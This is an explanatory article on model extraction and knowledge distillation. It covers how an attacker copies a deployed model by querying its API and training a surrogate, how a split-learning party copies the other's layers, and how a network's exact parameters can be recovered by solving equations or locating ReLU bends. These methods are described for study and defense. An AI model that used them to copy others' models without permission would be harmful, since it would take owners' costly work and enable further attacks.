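# Knowledge distillation and model extraction as threats to ownership of machine-learning models

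## What it means to copy a deployed model

In model extraction, someone who can use a machine-learning model but does not have its files copies its behaviour or parameters without the owner's permission. The copier usually sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to respond the same way. The original is called the victim model and the copy is called the surrogate. The training method is mostly knowledge distillation, which developers also use openly, for instance to make a small, cheap-to-run version of their own large model. In that setting, the two models are called the teacher and the student.

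The subject is about ten years old. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) described attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, that ran models for paying customers. Those models were fairly simple, but attackers now also target the largest language models. A related problem has appeared in joint training, where two parties each run part of a network and one tries to copy the other's part.

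### What there is to copy

A trained neural network is a long calculation that uses many fixed numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce it. The calculation proceeds in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists that the middle layers produce are called features, and the set of lists that a given layer produces from its inputs is its feature space. The network's architecture specifies the number, type, and width of the layers.

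Take a network that sorts photographs from a wildlife camera into fox, dog and deer. Its last layer produces three raw scores, the logits, say 4 for fox, 2 for dog and −1 for deer. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the calculation gives 0.876 for fox, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for deer. The full list of probabilities is the soft label, and the answer "fox" alone is the hard label. A language model does the same calculation over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words). It computes a logit for each token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

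To deploy a model is to put it to use on new inputs. An owner who wants to sell its use without giving it away keeps the parameters on private servers and offers an interface, usually an API, through which a customer's program submits an input and receives an output. There is a lot to protect. Someone had to gather and clean the data, pay for the computing, and know how to make the training work. Training Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, took 30.84 million GPU hours on up to 16,000 chips, as Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *Caliber* (2026); that is about eighty days with every chip running. (Meta publishes that model's files, so nobody needs to extract it. The figure only gives the scale of the expense.)

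The interface keeps the parameters private, but it must expose the model's behaviour, because that is what customers pay for. Any answer the owner sells can also be used to train a surrogate. With enough answers, a competitor could open a rival service at lower fees, which is the business harm that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber describe in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). This harm does not settle whether the owner has a legal right to stop the competitor.

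### The attacker's problem

Write $f$ for the victim and $g$ for the surrogate. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[D(f(x),\, g(x))\big] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ queries to } f.$$

This combines the objective that Wang and colleagues use with the query budget from the threat model in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

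In the wildlife example, $x$ is a photograph, $f(x)$ is the victim's output for it and $g(x)$ is the surrogate's. $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The simplest choice is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ; with soft labels, $D$ can compare the whole lists of probabilities. $P$ is the mix of photographs that matters for the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that mix. Suppose half the photographs show foxes, 40% dogs and 10% deer, and suppose the surrogate matches the victim on 96% of the foxes, 90% of the dogs and only 50% of the deer. The expected discrepancy is

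$$0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.11.$$

The two models therefore agree on 89% of the photographs. This rate of agreement is the surrogate's fidelity, while its accuracy is the rate at which it gives the true answer. If the camera is moved to a deer park, where half the photographs show deer, a quarter show foxes and a quarter show dogs, the same two models agree on only 71.5% of them. A claim that someone has "copied" a model therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

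$B$ is the number of inputs the attacker can submit. Money, the provider's usage caps and the risk that unusual traffic attracts attention all limit it. Budgets vary widely in the literature. Oliynyk and colleagues ran attacks on image classifiers with 1,000 to 45,000 queries, while earlier attacks that relied on artificial images usually needed millions. An attack can easily look like a better method just because it used a hundred times as many queries, so *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives six attacks on language models the same budget.

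The attacker cannot compute the expectation above, since that would require the victim's output on every relevant input. Instead, the attacker trains the surrogate to minimise the total discrepancy on at most $B$ recorded pairs. A surrogate can match the victim closely on those pairs and still differ from it on many other relevant inputs. In one experiment, Oliynyk and colleagues trained surrogates on 1,000 synthetic pictures that their victims had labelled. The surrogates agreed with the victims on 89% to 96% of further synthetic pictures but on only 66% to 67% of real test photographs, so an attacker who tested only on synthetic pictures would have overestimated the agreement on real ones.

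Both under the formula and in practice, $g$ can have a different architecture from $f$. Oliynyk and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their victim models were SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters, and ResNet-34, with about 21 million. The attacker saw only hard labels. The table gives fidelity after 45,000 queries, and its ResNet-34 victim is the one pretrained on a larger image collection.

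| Surrogate | Fidelity to the SimpleNet victim | Fidelity to the ResNet-34 victim |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.0% | 96.8% |

The best copy of SimpleNet used a different architecture. For the ResNet-34 victim, a ResNet-34 surrogate did best, but ResNet-18 was less than 1.5 percentage points behind and did better with only 1,000 queries. It seems to matter more that the surrogate's architecture can handle the task and the amount of data the attacker has than that it matches the victim's. These conditions favoured the attacker, who queried the victims with images from the collection used to train them. When the researchers switched to CINIC-10, a different collection covering the same ten classes, ResNet-18's fidelity to the ResNet-34 victim fell from 95.4% to 91.8%, which is still a close copy. Architecture matters much more when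 the attacker wants to recover the victim's actual parameters, which is a harder goal.

### What the attacker can see

How hard a model is to copy depends on what its owner reveals. The table below lists the possibilities, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Access | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | "fox" |
| Soft labels or logits | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006; or 4, 2, −1 |
| Text only | a language model's finished answer |
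| Text with reasoning traces | the answer and the step-by-step text that came before it |
| Internal features or gradients | number lists from inside the network, or the correction signals that pass through it in training |
| Part of the network | some of the layers, parameters included |

A hard label gives only the chosen class, one of three in the wildlife case. A soft label also shows that the picture looked somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a deer, and a surrogate can train on that too. Logits carry slightly more information, because the softmax discards any amount added equally to every logit. The 2016 attacks exploited confidence scores of this kind, which major prediction services routinely returned at the time. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that the weaker attacks available without these scores needed up to 100 times as many queries. Oliynyk and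 colleagues reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that every paper that compared hard labels with probabilities got better surrogates from probabilities. Their own attacks reached the fidelities in the table above with hard labels alone, so hiding the probabilities makes extraction harder but does not prevent it.

Text is harder to place on this scale. Each token of an answer is in effect a hard label from a huge vocabulary. A page of text contains hundreds of these labels, but each one reveals less than the probabilities for that token would. Wang and colleagues point out that some commercial language-model services also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, so customers of those services get both the text and some of the probabilities.

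A reasoning trace is the text a language model produces on the way to its final answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "42", the trace contains a worked solution that a surrogate can imitate, while the answer alone gives it almost nothing to imitate. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such traces between models, which could make distilling a rival cheaper.

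The last two kinds of access arise when parties train a model together, and rarely come with an ordinary customer account. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's numbers would raise or lower its error, and joint training often requires one party to send gradients to another. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) examines a system in which many clients run the first part of a network and a server runs the rest. The server can block ordinary extraction by refusing all prediction queries, but it must still send gradients back to the clients. The paper presents five ways a malicious client can extract the server's part of the network by querying for these gradients.

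The server can also be the one that copies the client's model. In split learning, a client, perhaps a hospital with private records, runs a network's first layers and sends the resulting features, known as smashed data, to a server that holds and runs the rest. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, showed that the server can use its own layers to train a pseudo-client, a network that replaces the client's layers and may have a completely different structure. Apart from those layers, the server needs only a small dataset for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% of the size of the client's. It submits no queries to the client's layers, so $B$ is zero. Where the two parties share the revenue from the joint model, the server has a motive to do this, because with a good pseudo-client it no longer needs the client.

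An attacker's access to a model differs from their knowledge of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes an attack as black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings, white-box when the attacker knows everything about it, and gray-box in between. Most extraction from commercial services is black-box. Split learning is an unusual case, because an attacker who runs the server holds half the network but knows nothing about the structure of the half they want to copy.

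### Neighbouring attacks

People often use "model theft" for several different acts, and extraction is only one of them.

Someone who takes the weight files holds $f$ itself and has no need to query it or train a surrogate. The French company Mistral lost control of a model this way. An employee of one of its early customers released the files of an older Mistral model, as the company's chief executive confirmed in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The released version was not quite the original, because someone had quantized it (rounded its parameters to save space), but it still came from the files rather than from the model's answers. The remedy for that kind of loss is ordinary security that controls who can reach the files.

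Training-data recovery extracts the examples used to train a model rather than copying the model itself. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial language models could reproduce text from published books, though not in every attempt. In such cases, the injured party may well be an author rather than the model's owner. Zhao and colleagues count training-data recovery as a form of model extraction, reasoning that the data is the source of the model's behaviour. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify the two separately, with extraction running from model to model and data recovery from model to data. Separate categories are better for questions of ownership, because both what is taken and who loses it can differ.

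Model inversion recovers a model's inputs from its outputs or features. An early attack inferred sensitive genomic information about individuals. A later one, described in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, used a face-recognition model's confidence scores to reconstruct faces. The term also covers recovering the exact text given to a language model, where the loss falls on whoever typed it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under conditions that standard language models meet, two different texts never produce the same internal features. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from those features. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

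One attack can help an attacker carry out another. An attacker with a good surrogate can study it at leisure to prepare an inversion attack on the victim, and the split-learning server of Gao and Zhang uses its pseudo-client both to replace the client and to reconstruct the client's private inputs. A defense against one attack does not necessarily stop another. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, defends against data reconstruction, but NIST warns that it does not guarantee protection against extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data and not the model.

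## Knowledge distillation: training one model on another's outputs

Distillation began as a way to make accurate models more efficient. The most accurate system for a task is often an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, and running all of them on every input takes a lot of time and memory. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) presented a way to compress large ensembles into smaller, faster models, usually without losing much accuracy. They had in mind uses such as hearing aids, which have little computing power. They ran the ensemble on unlabelled data and trained a neural network on its predictions.

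Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They treated a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so any network that can compute roughly the same mapping can acquire it. They argued that people tend to identify this knowledge with the network's parameters, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could hold it.

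### Temperature and the loss

A well-trained classifier is usually so confident that its soft labels look almost like hard ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are the other way round. The figures show which 2s resemble 3s and which resemble 7s, but they are too close to zero to have much effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

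$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities without changing their order. Take another photograph from the wildlife camera, with logits of 5 for fox, 3 for dog and 1 for deer. A student could train on any of these targets (rounding means that the rows need not sum to exactly 1):

| Target | Fox | Dog | Deer |
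|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, $T=1$ | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Soft label, $T=4$ | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Both soft labels give dog a higher probability than deer, a ranking the hard label cannot show. At $T=4$ the two wrong classes together have about half of the probability, up from 13%, so they influence the student much more.

The loss measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

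$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose the student gives this photograph logits of 5 for fox, 1 for dog and 3 for deer. It has the right answer at the right confidence, but it has dog and deer the wrong way round. Ordinary training on the hard label gives it a loss of $-\ln 0.867 = 0.14$, exactly what a student that matched the teacher perfectly would get, so nothing in that loss would correct the mistake. The divergence from the teacher's soft label is 0.20 at $T=1$. At $T=4$ it is 0.06, but the full loss multiplies this term by $T^2$, which makes it 0.97.

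The full loss mixes the soft-label term with ordinary training on the true class $y$:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + \alpha \big(-\ln q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. (Hinton and colleagues write the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs only by a term that does not depend on the student.) The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink roughly as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also shift the balance between soft and true labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on the true labels. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

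The temperature also decides which of the teacher's scores the student works hardest to match. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits, $v_i$ for the teacher's and $N$ for the number of classes. Before the $T^2$ correction, the gradient of the soft-label term is

$$\frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i),$$

where the approximation holds at high temperatures if each set of logits averages zero. In that limit the student simply matches the logits, as Caruana and his collaborators had already done. Every logit then counts equally, including strongly negative ones that the teacher's own training barely constrained and that may be mostly noise. A small student can waste effort on these. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with 30 units per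 layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Language models seem to need lower temperatures. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, got the best results at $T=2$, and at $T=5$ one student with 0.5 billion parameters scored only 8.3% on mathematics problems.

Raising the temperature adds no information. The logarithms of the ordinary probabilities equal the logits up to a constant, so anyone who receives the full list of probabilities can compute the softened version without the owner's help. Rounding the probabilities would interfere with this calculation, because the small ones would become zero.

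### What the soft labels contribute

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146, and the same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction to the student's built-in bias against the class it had never seen, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. (The researchers chose the size of the correction using the test set, so the figure is somewhat flattering.)

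They also tried the method on a speech-recognition network similar to the one in Android voice search. Averaging ten such networks raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single distilled network of the original size reached 60.8%, which kept more than 80% of the improvement and took a tenth of the computation to run.

The small digit network that made 146 errors had no regularisation to stop it from fitting its training examples too closely. Almost any soft targets discourage overconfidence, and some researchers have argued that distillation helps mainly for this reason and that the content of the teacher's probabilities matters little. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by comparing distillation with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly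 over the others. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The teacher trained on the whole training set, and the students trained on a fraction of it.

| Share of the data available to the student | True labels only | With label smoothing | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
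| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Distillation added 25 points when the student had a tenth of the data and only 2 when it had all of it, while smoothing added about half a point regardless of the amount of data, so the content of the soft labels clearly matters. A distilled student with 40% of the data did as well as an ordinary one with all of it. Replacing the soft labels with the teacher's hard labels consistently reduced the benefit. These results suggest that distillation helps most when someone has little data of their own, as a copier often does. It does not always save computation, because the teacher has to process every example too. In two of three language-model comparisons, distillation took more computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality.

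### Matching hidden layers

A student can also learn from the teacher's middle layers. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) trains students that have more layers than the teacher but fewer units in each. Such networks take little compute to run but are hard to train, and soft labels alone did not help enough. *FitNets* therefore trains a middle layer of the student to predict the features in a middle layer of the teacher.

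The two layers usually differ in width. If the teacher's layer produces 512 numbers and the student's produces 128, nobody can subtract one list from the other. Romero and colleagues put a small adapter network $r$ on top of the student's layer to convert its features to the teacher's size, and trained the adapter and the student's lower layers together to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| u(x) - r(v(x)) \big\|^2,$$

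where $u(x)$ is the teacher's feature list for input $x$ and $v(x)$ is the student's. In a second stage they trained the whole student with the ordinary distillation loss. On CIFAR-10, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, against 90.2% for its teacher with about 9 million. The eleventh layer of that student had trained on the second layer of the teacher. When the researchers trained the student's lower half on the true labels instead of the teacher's features, the second stage failed to learn.

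Feature distillation requires the teacher's internal features for every training input, which the owner has and an API customer does not. A student's features can still come to resemble the teacher's without that access. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar, a comparison that works even when individual units do not correspond. Image classifiers trained only on the teacher's logits ended up closer to it on this measure than classifiers trained on true labels, especially when data were scarce. Their language models did not show this effect, and the distilled ones were often further from the teacher than the ordinary ones. The image result is relevant to the pseudo-client attack on split learning, where an attacker also obtains similar features without seeing the victim's features for the attacker's own inputs.

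### Following the teacher's training

A fully trained teacher can be a hard target for a small student. In *Knowledge Distillation via Route Constrained Optimization*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2019) saved copies of a teacher at different points in its training on CIFAR-100 and trained a separate student on each copy. The later students were more accurate, but they fell further behind their teachers. After 10 passes through the data, the teacher was 53.1% accurate and its student 51.2%. After 240 passes, the teacher was 79.5% accurate, but the student of that copy reached only 68.7%.

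To address this, Jin and colleagues trained one student on several of these copies in order. The student first learns to match an early version of the teacher, then successively later ones, and finally the finished model. To choose the copies, they measured how far each later version had moved from what the student could already reproduce, and picked the last one before the gap became too large. This usually gave about four stages. The student's accuracy rose from 68.7% with ordinary distillation to 70.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.8% to 68.2% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes.

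Those gains came with several times as much training, but the sequence of teachers still scored higher, 65.0% to 60.8%, when Jin and colleagues gave both methods the same number of passes, using a smaller student. The order of the targets therefore helps even without extra training. Owners can easily use this method because they have saved copies of the model's earlier versions. A customer who queries the finished model cannot see those versions, whereas the server in split learning takes part in the training from the start.

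### Training on generated text

Language models complicate the basic method because an answer is a sequence of tokens. The direct extension compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each next token, given the same preceding text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, call this word-level distillation and point out a weakness. A model in use has to continue from its own earlier words, so one wrong prediction can lead to others. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. For an input $x$, with $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the loss would be

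$$-\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln q(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\ln q(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

The sum on the left runs over every possible output sentence $y$, which is far too many to compute. On the right, Kim and Rush replace the sum with a single sentence $\hat{y}$, the most probable output of the teacher that beam search finds. Beam search builds a sentence step by step, keeping several promising partial sentences at each step. In practice, they train a teacher, use it to translate all the training inputs, and train the student on those translations as if a person had written them.

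This approximation gave good results, even though the sentence that the English–German teacher produced by always taking the most probable next word held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, and all are for translations produced by beam search.

| English–German model | Parameters | BLEU |
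|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 19.5 |
| Student without distillation | 84 million | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level | 84 million | 17.7 |
| Student, sequence-level | 84 million | 19.0 |

The distilled student did almost as well (18.9) when it took the most probable word at each step, which made it about ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search. Kim and Rush think the method works because the student can concentrate on the sentences the teacher would produce. The student put 16.9% of its probability on its most probable translation, against 0.9% for an undistilled model of the same size. It was also much worse at predicting human translations word by word, so it had learned the teacher's typical output but not the full range of its probabilities.

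*Sequence-level* distillation uses only the text the teacher produces. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, also calls it hard distillation, because the targets are single words, or offline distillation, because the teacher can produce them all in advance. The student's developer needs only sentences to translate, not reference translations. If the teacher samples its answers at random, its text can still carry some information about its probabilities. For example, if the teacher has a 70% chance of giving one answer and a 30% chance of giving another, many samples will contain the two in about that proportion, and a student trained on all of them will tend towards the same split.

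Developers now use both text and probabilities to distil their own language models. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes students trained on a teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used text alone in 2025 when it fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes using both. Small models first trained on text from larger ones, then wrote their own answers and adjusted their probabilities on that text to match the larger model's. The second stage addresses the problem Kim and Rush raised, because the student is corrected on its own text, which is what it has to continue when it is used.

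Ramesh and colleagues compared three distillation methods on Qwen and Llama models. Sequence-level distillation trained on the teacher's text, and the other two methods used the teacher's probabilities. All three beat ordinary fine-tuning on existing examples in mathematics and common-sense questions, with no significant difference between them on average. In following open-ended instructions, the two methods that used probabilities clearly beat fine-tuning, while sequence-level distillation did no better than fine-tuning. An outsider who can collect only text may therefore lose more on some tasks than on others. However, the fine-tuning baseline had a ready-made set of good examples, and a copier without one could still gain a lot from the teacher's text.

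The student's size also mattered. Distillation added 10.4% on mathematics for a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters but only 0.2% for one with 7 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter student did better with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with one twice that size, so the largest teacher was not always the best choice.

### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that even a successful student often gives different answers from its teacher, including when the two networks have identical architectures and a perfect match is possible in principle. They did get a near-perfect copy in an easy case, where the teacher was a small digit classifier that was right only about 85% of the time. The student agreed with it on over 99% of test images, which means the student had copied most of its mistakes.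 With a larger network on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% however many artificial images they added to the training set. The highest agreement in a wide search over training methods, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, was 86%.

More data helped only slightly, and a larger student hardly helped at all. The main obstacle was the training process, which could not find the matching parameters even though they existed. In one test, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the student's training images after 300 passes and on only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's parameters. When the teacher's parameters made up 25% of the blend, training still ended in a poor match, but at 37.5% the agreement rose to nearly 100%. An outsider who has only the teacher's outputs cannot use this method because it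 requires the teacher's parameters.

These figures are lower than the 96.8% fidelity that Oliynyk and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, but the tasks are very different. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, whether or not one copied the other. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is much lower, so the minimum agreement is lower too. Stanton and colleagues checked for this effect by training students on a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of copying without a comparison to the agreement between unrelated models of similar quality.

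A student that disagrees with its teacher is not necessarily worse. Stanton and colleagues found that when the two had the same architecture, the student could be more accurate than the teacher, and matching the teacher more closely made it less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble, closer matching helped a little. Lanzillotta and colleagues also never saw perfect agreement, but they found a stronger link between agreement and performance. Across different amounts of training data, the students that gained most from distillation were also the ones whose agreement with the teacher had risen most.

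The link looks weaker in language models. Ramesh and colleagues found that students' final answers matched the teacher's up to 94.5% of the time on one set of arithmetic problems, but higher agreement did not reliably accompany better performance, and on that set the relationship was negative. The similarity between the student's written reasoning and the teacher's had almost no relation to performance. They measured similarity by word overlap and by comparing the meaning of whole texts, and neither method checks whether two solutions follow the same logical steps. The students still depended on the teacher. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

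A competitor can therefore gain much of the usefulness of an owner's model without replicating it. The distilled model might serve customers as well as the original while answering a fifth of their questions differently.

None of these procedures depends on who owns the teacher. The attacker that Wang and colleagues describe copies a model through its API by minimising the same temperature-scaled Kullback–Leibler loss as Hinton and colleagues' student, without the true-label term. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an unauthorised distiller who collects a commercial model's responses and fine-tunes a student on them, much as Kim and Rush trained theirs on a teacher's translations. Such a copier usually has less access to the teacher than the owner does and can make only a limited number of queries, but the training code can be identical. Whether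 the copying is authorised depends on the owner's permission and the terms of service.

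## Three standards for a successful copy, and exact recovery of parameters

A distilled model can serve customers well yet answer a fifth of their questions differently from the original, so whether it is a good copy depends on the standard used. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three standards. The table gives them for a victim $f$, a surrogate $g$ and the true answer $y$.

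| Standard | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | how often the surrogate is right | $\Pr[g(x) = y]$ |
| Fidelity | how often the surrogate gives the victim's answer, right or wrong | $\Pr[g(x) = f(x)]$ |
| Functional equivalence | the same output on every input | $g(x) = f(x)$ for all $x$ |

Accuracy and fidelity depend on the mix of inputs used to measure them, while functional equivalence requires the copy to match the original on every input. Functional equivalence is also the most that anyone can achieve from outputs alone, because networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the parameters without changing any outputs.

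### A better model or a closer copy

Suppose a victim model is right on 90% of inputs. Surrogate A is right on 92% but gives the victim's answer on 85%. Surrogate B is right on 90% and gives the victim's answer on 99%. Over 1,000 inputs, A can repeat at most 15 of the victim's 100 errors, and B can repeat at most 95.

| | Right answers | Same answer as the victim | Victim's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
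| Surrogate A | 920 | 850 | 0 to 15 |
| Surrogate B | 900 | 990 | 90 to 95 |

A competitor who wants to sell answers should prefer A, because it corrects at least 70 of the victim's errors and makes at most 65 new ones. Customers rarely care whether a model makes the same mistakes as another company's model.

Someone preparing further attacks should prefer B. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model err. An attacker can search for them on a surrogate, where the owner cannot see the attempts, and then send only the finished ones to the victim. These examples fool the victim more often when the two models are similar. When Jagielski and colleagues made adversarial examples on surrogates whose parameters they had recovered almost exactly, all the examples also fooled the victim. B's 99% might still mislead this attacker if it was measured on ordinary inputs.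 In another of their experiments, on small pictures of clothing, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 93% of normal test pictures but only 67% of adversarial ones.

An owner trying to prove copying has a much stronger case against B than against A. High overall agreement proves little, so the useful evidence is the errors that B shares with the victim. Unrelated models can also make the same mistakes, for instance on blurred pictures, so the owner would have to show that the overlap is unusually large. A's low agreement does not rule out copying, because its developer might have trained it on the victim's answers and then improved it with better data.

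Neither surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim, and training on a victim's answers is unlikely to produce one that is. In the clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the surrogate the victim's training pictures, initial parameters and order of examples. The only remaining difference was small irregularities in the graphics chip's arithmetic, yet fidelity on test pictures reached only 93.7%. An attacker who wants functional equivalence therefore has to calculate the parameters directly.

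No such calculation can be efficient for every network. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network that outputs zero except on a tiny part of its input space. If each input can take 256 values, as a pixel can, a network with only 12 hidden units can output zero on all but one part in $256^4$ (about 4.3 billion) of that space. An attacker may need billions of queries just to find that part. Practical attacks assume that ordinary trained networks do not behave this way.

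### Solving equations

Logistic regression is a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b.$$

The equation on the right is linear in the three unknowns $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, so three suitable queries determine them.

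| Query | Victim's output | Left side of the linear equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b = 0$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | $w_2 = -1$ |

The attacker can now compute the victim's output for any input without querying the model. For (1, 1), the output is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. The only error comes from rounding the three outputs.

A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so copying it takes $d+1$ queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the surrogates gave the victim's label on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was very expensive to train can be as cheap to copy as one that was not.

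In the same paper, the researchers tried equation solving on a neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters. No formula gives the solution in that case, so they searched for parameters that fitted the recorded outputs, much as in ordinary training. With 11,125 queries, the surrogate matched the victim on 99.96% of test inputs. That is very high fidelity, but the search can stop at parameters that fit the recorded outputs and still give different outputs from the victim's on other inputs.

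### Finding where a network bends

A better method exists for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output changes linearly with its input until a unit switches on or off. The slope then changes abruptly, and an attacker can work out the unit's weights from that change.

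Suppose a network has two inputs and one of its hidden units computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, which the next layer multiplies by 5. The unit switches between off and on at (1, 1), among other points. Close to that point, the attacker measures the slopes of the network's output along the two inputs and gets 3 and 4 where the unit is off, and 13 and −1 where it is on. The other units are in the same state on both sides, so subtracting the slopes cancels their contribution and leaves 10 and −5. The unit's weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1. Its weighted sum plus bias is zero at (1, 1), so if the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the bias must be −1.

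The subtraction cannot distinguish weights of 2 and −1 with a multiplier of 5 from weights of 10 and −5 with a multiplier of 1, but both versions compute the same function. The sign still has to be determined, because a unit with weights −2 and 1 and a bias of 1 would produce the same bend but would be on where the real unit is off. Jagielski and colleagues determine the sign by changing the input so that only this unit's sum moves away from zero, once upwards and once downwards. The output changes only when the unit switches on.

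The attacker finds the bends by following a straight line through the input space and comparing the slopes at two points. If the slopes differ, there is a bend between the points, and the attacker narrows the interval until it contains only one. Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer. They reached 99.3% fidelity on networks with 400,000 parameters by recovering the first layer directly and then training to correct the remaining errors.

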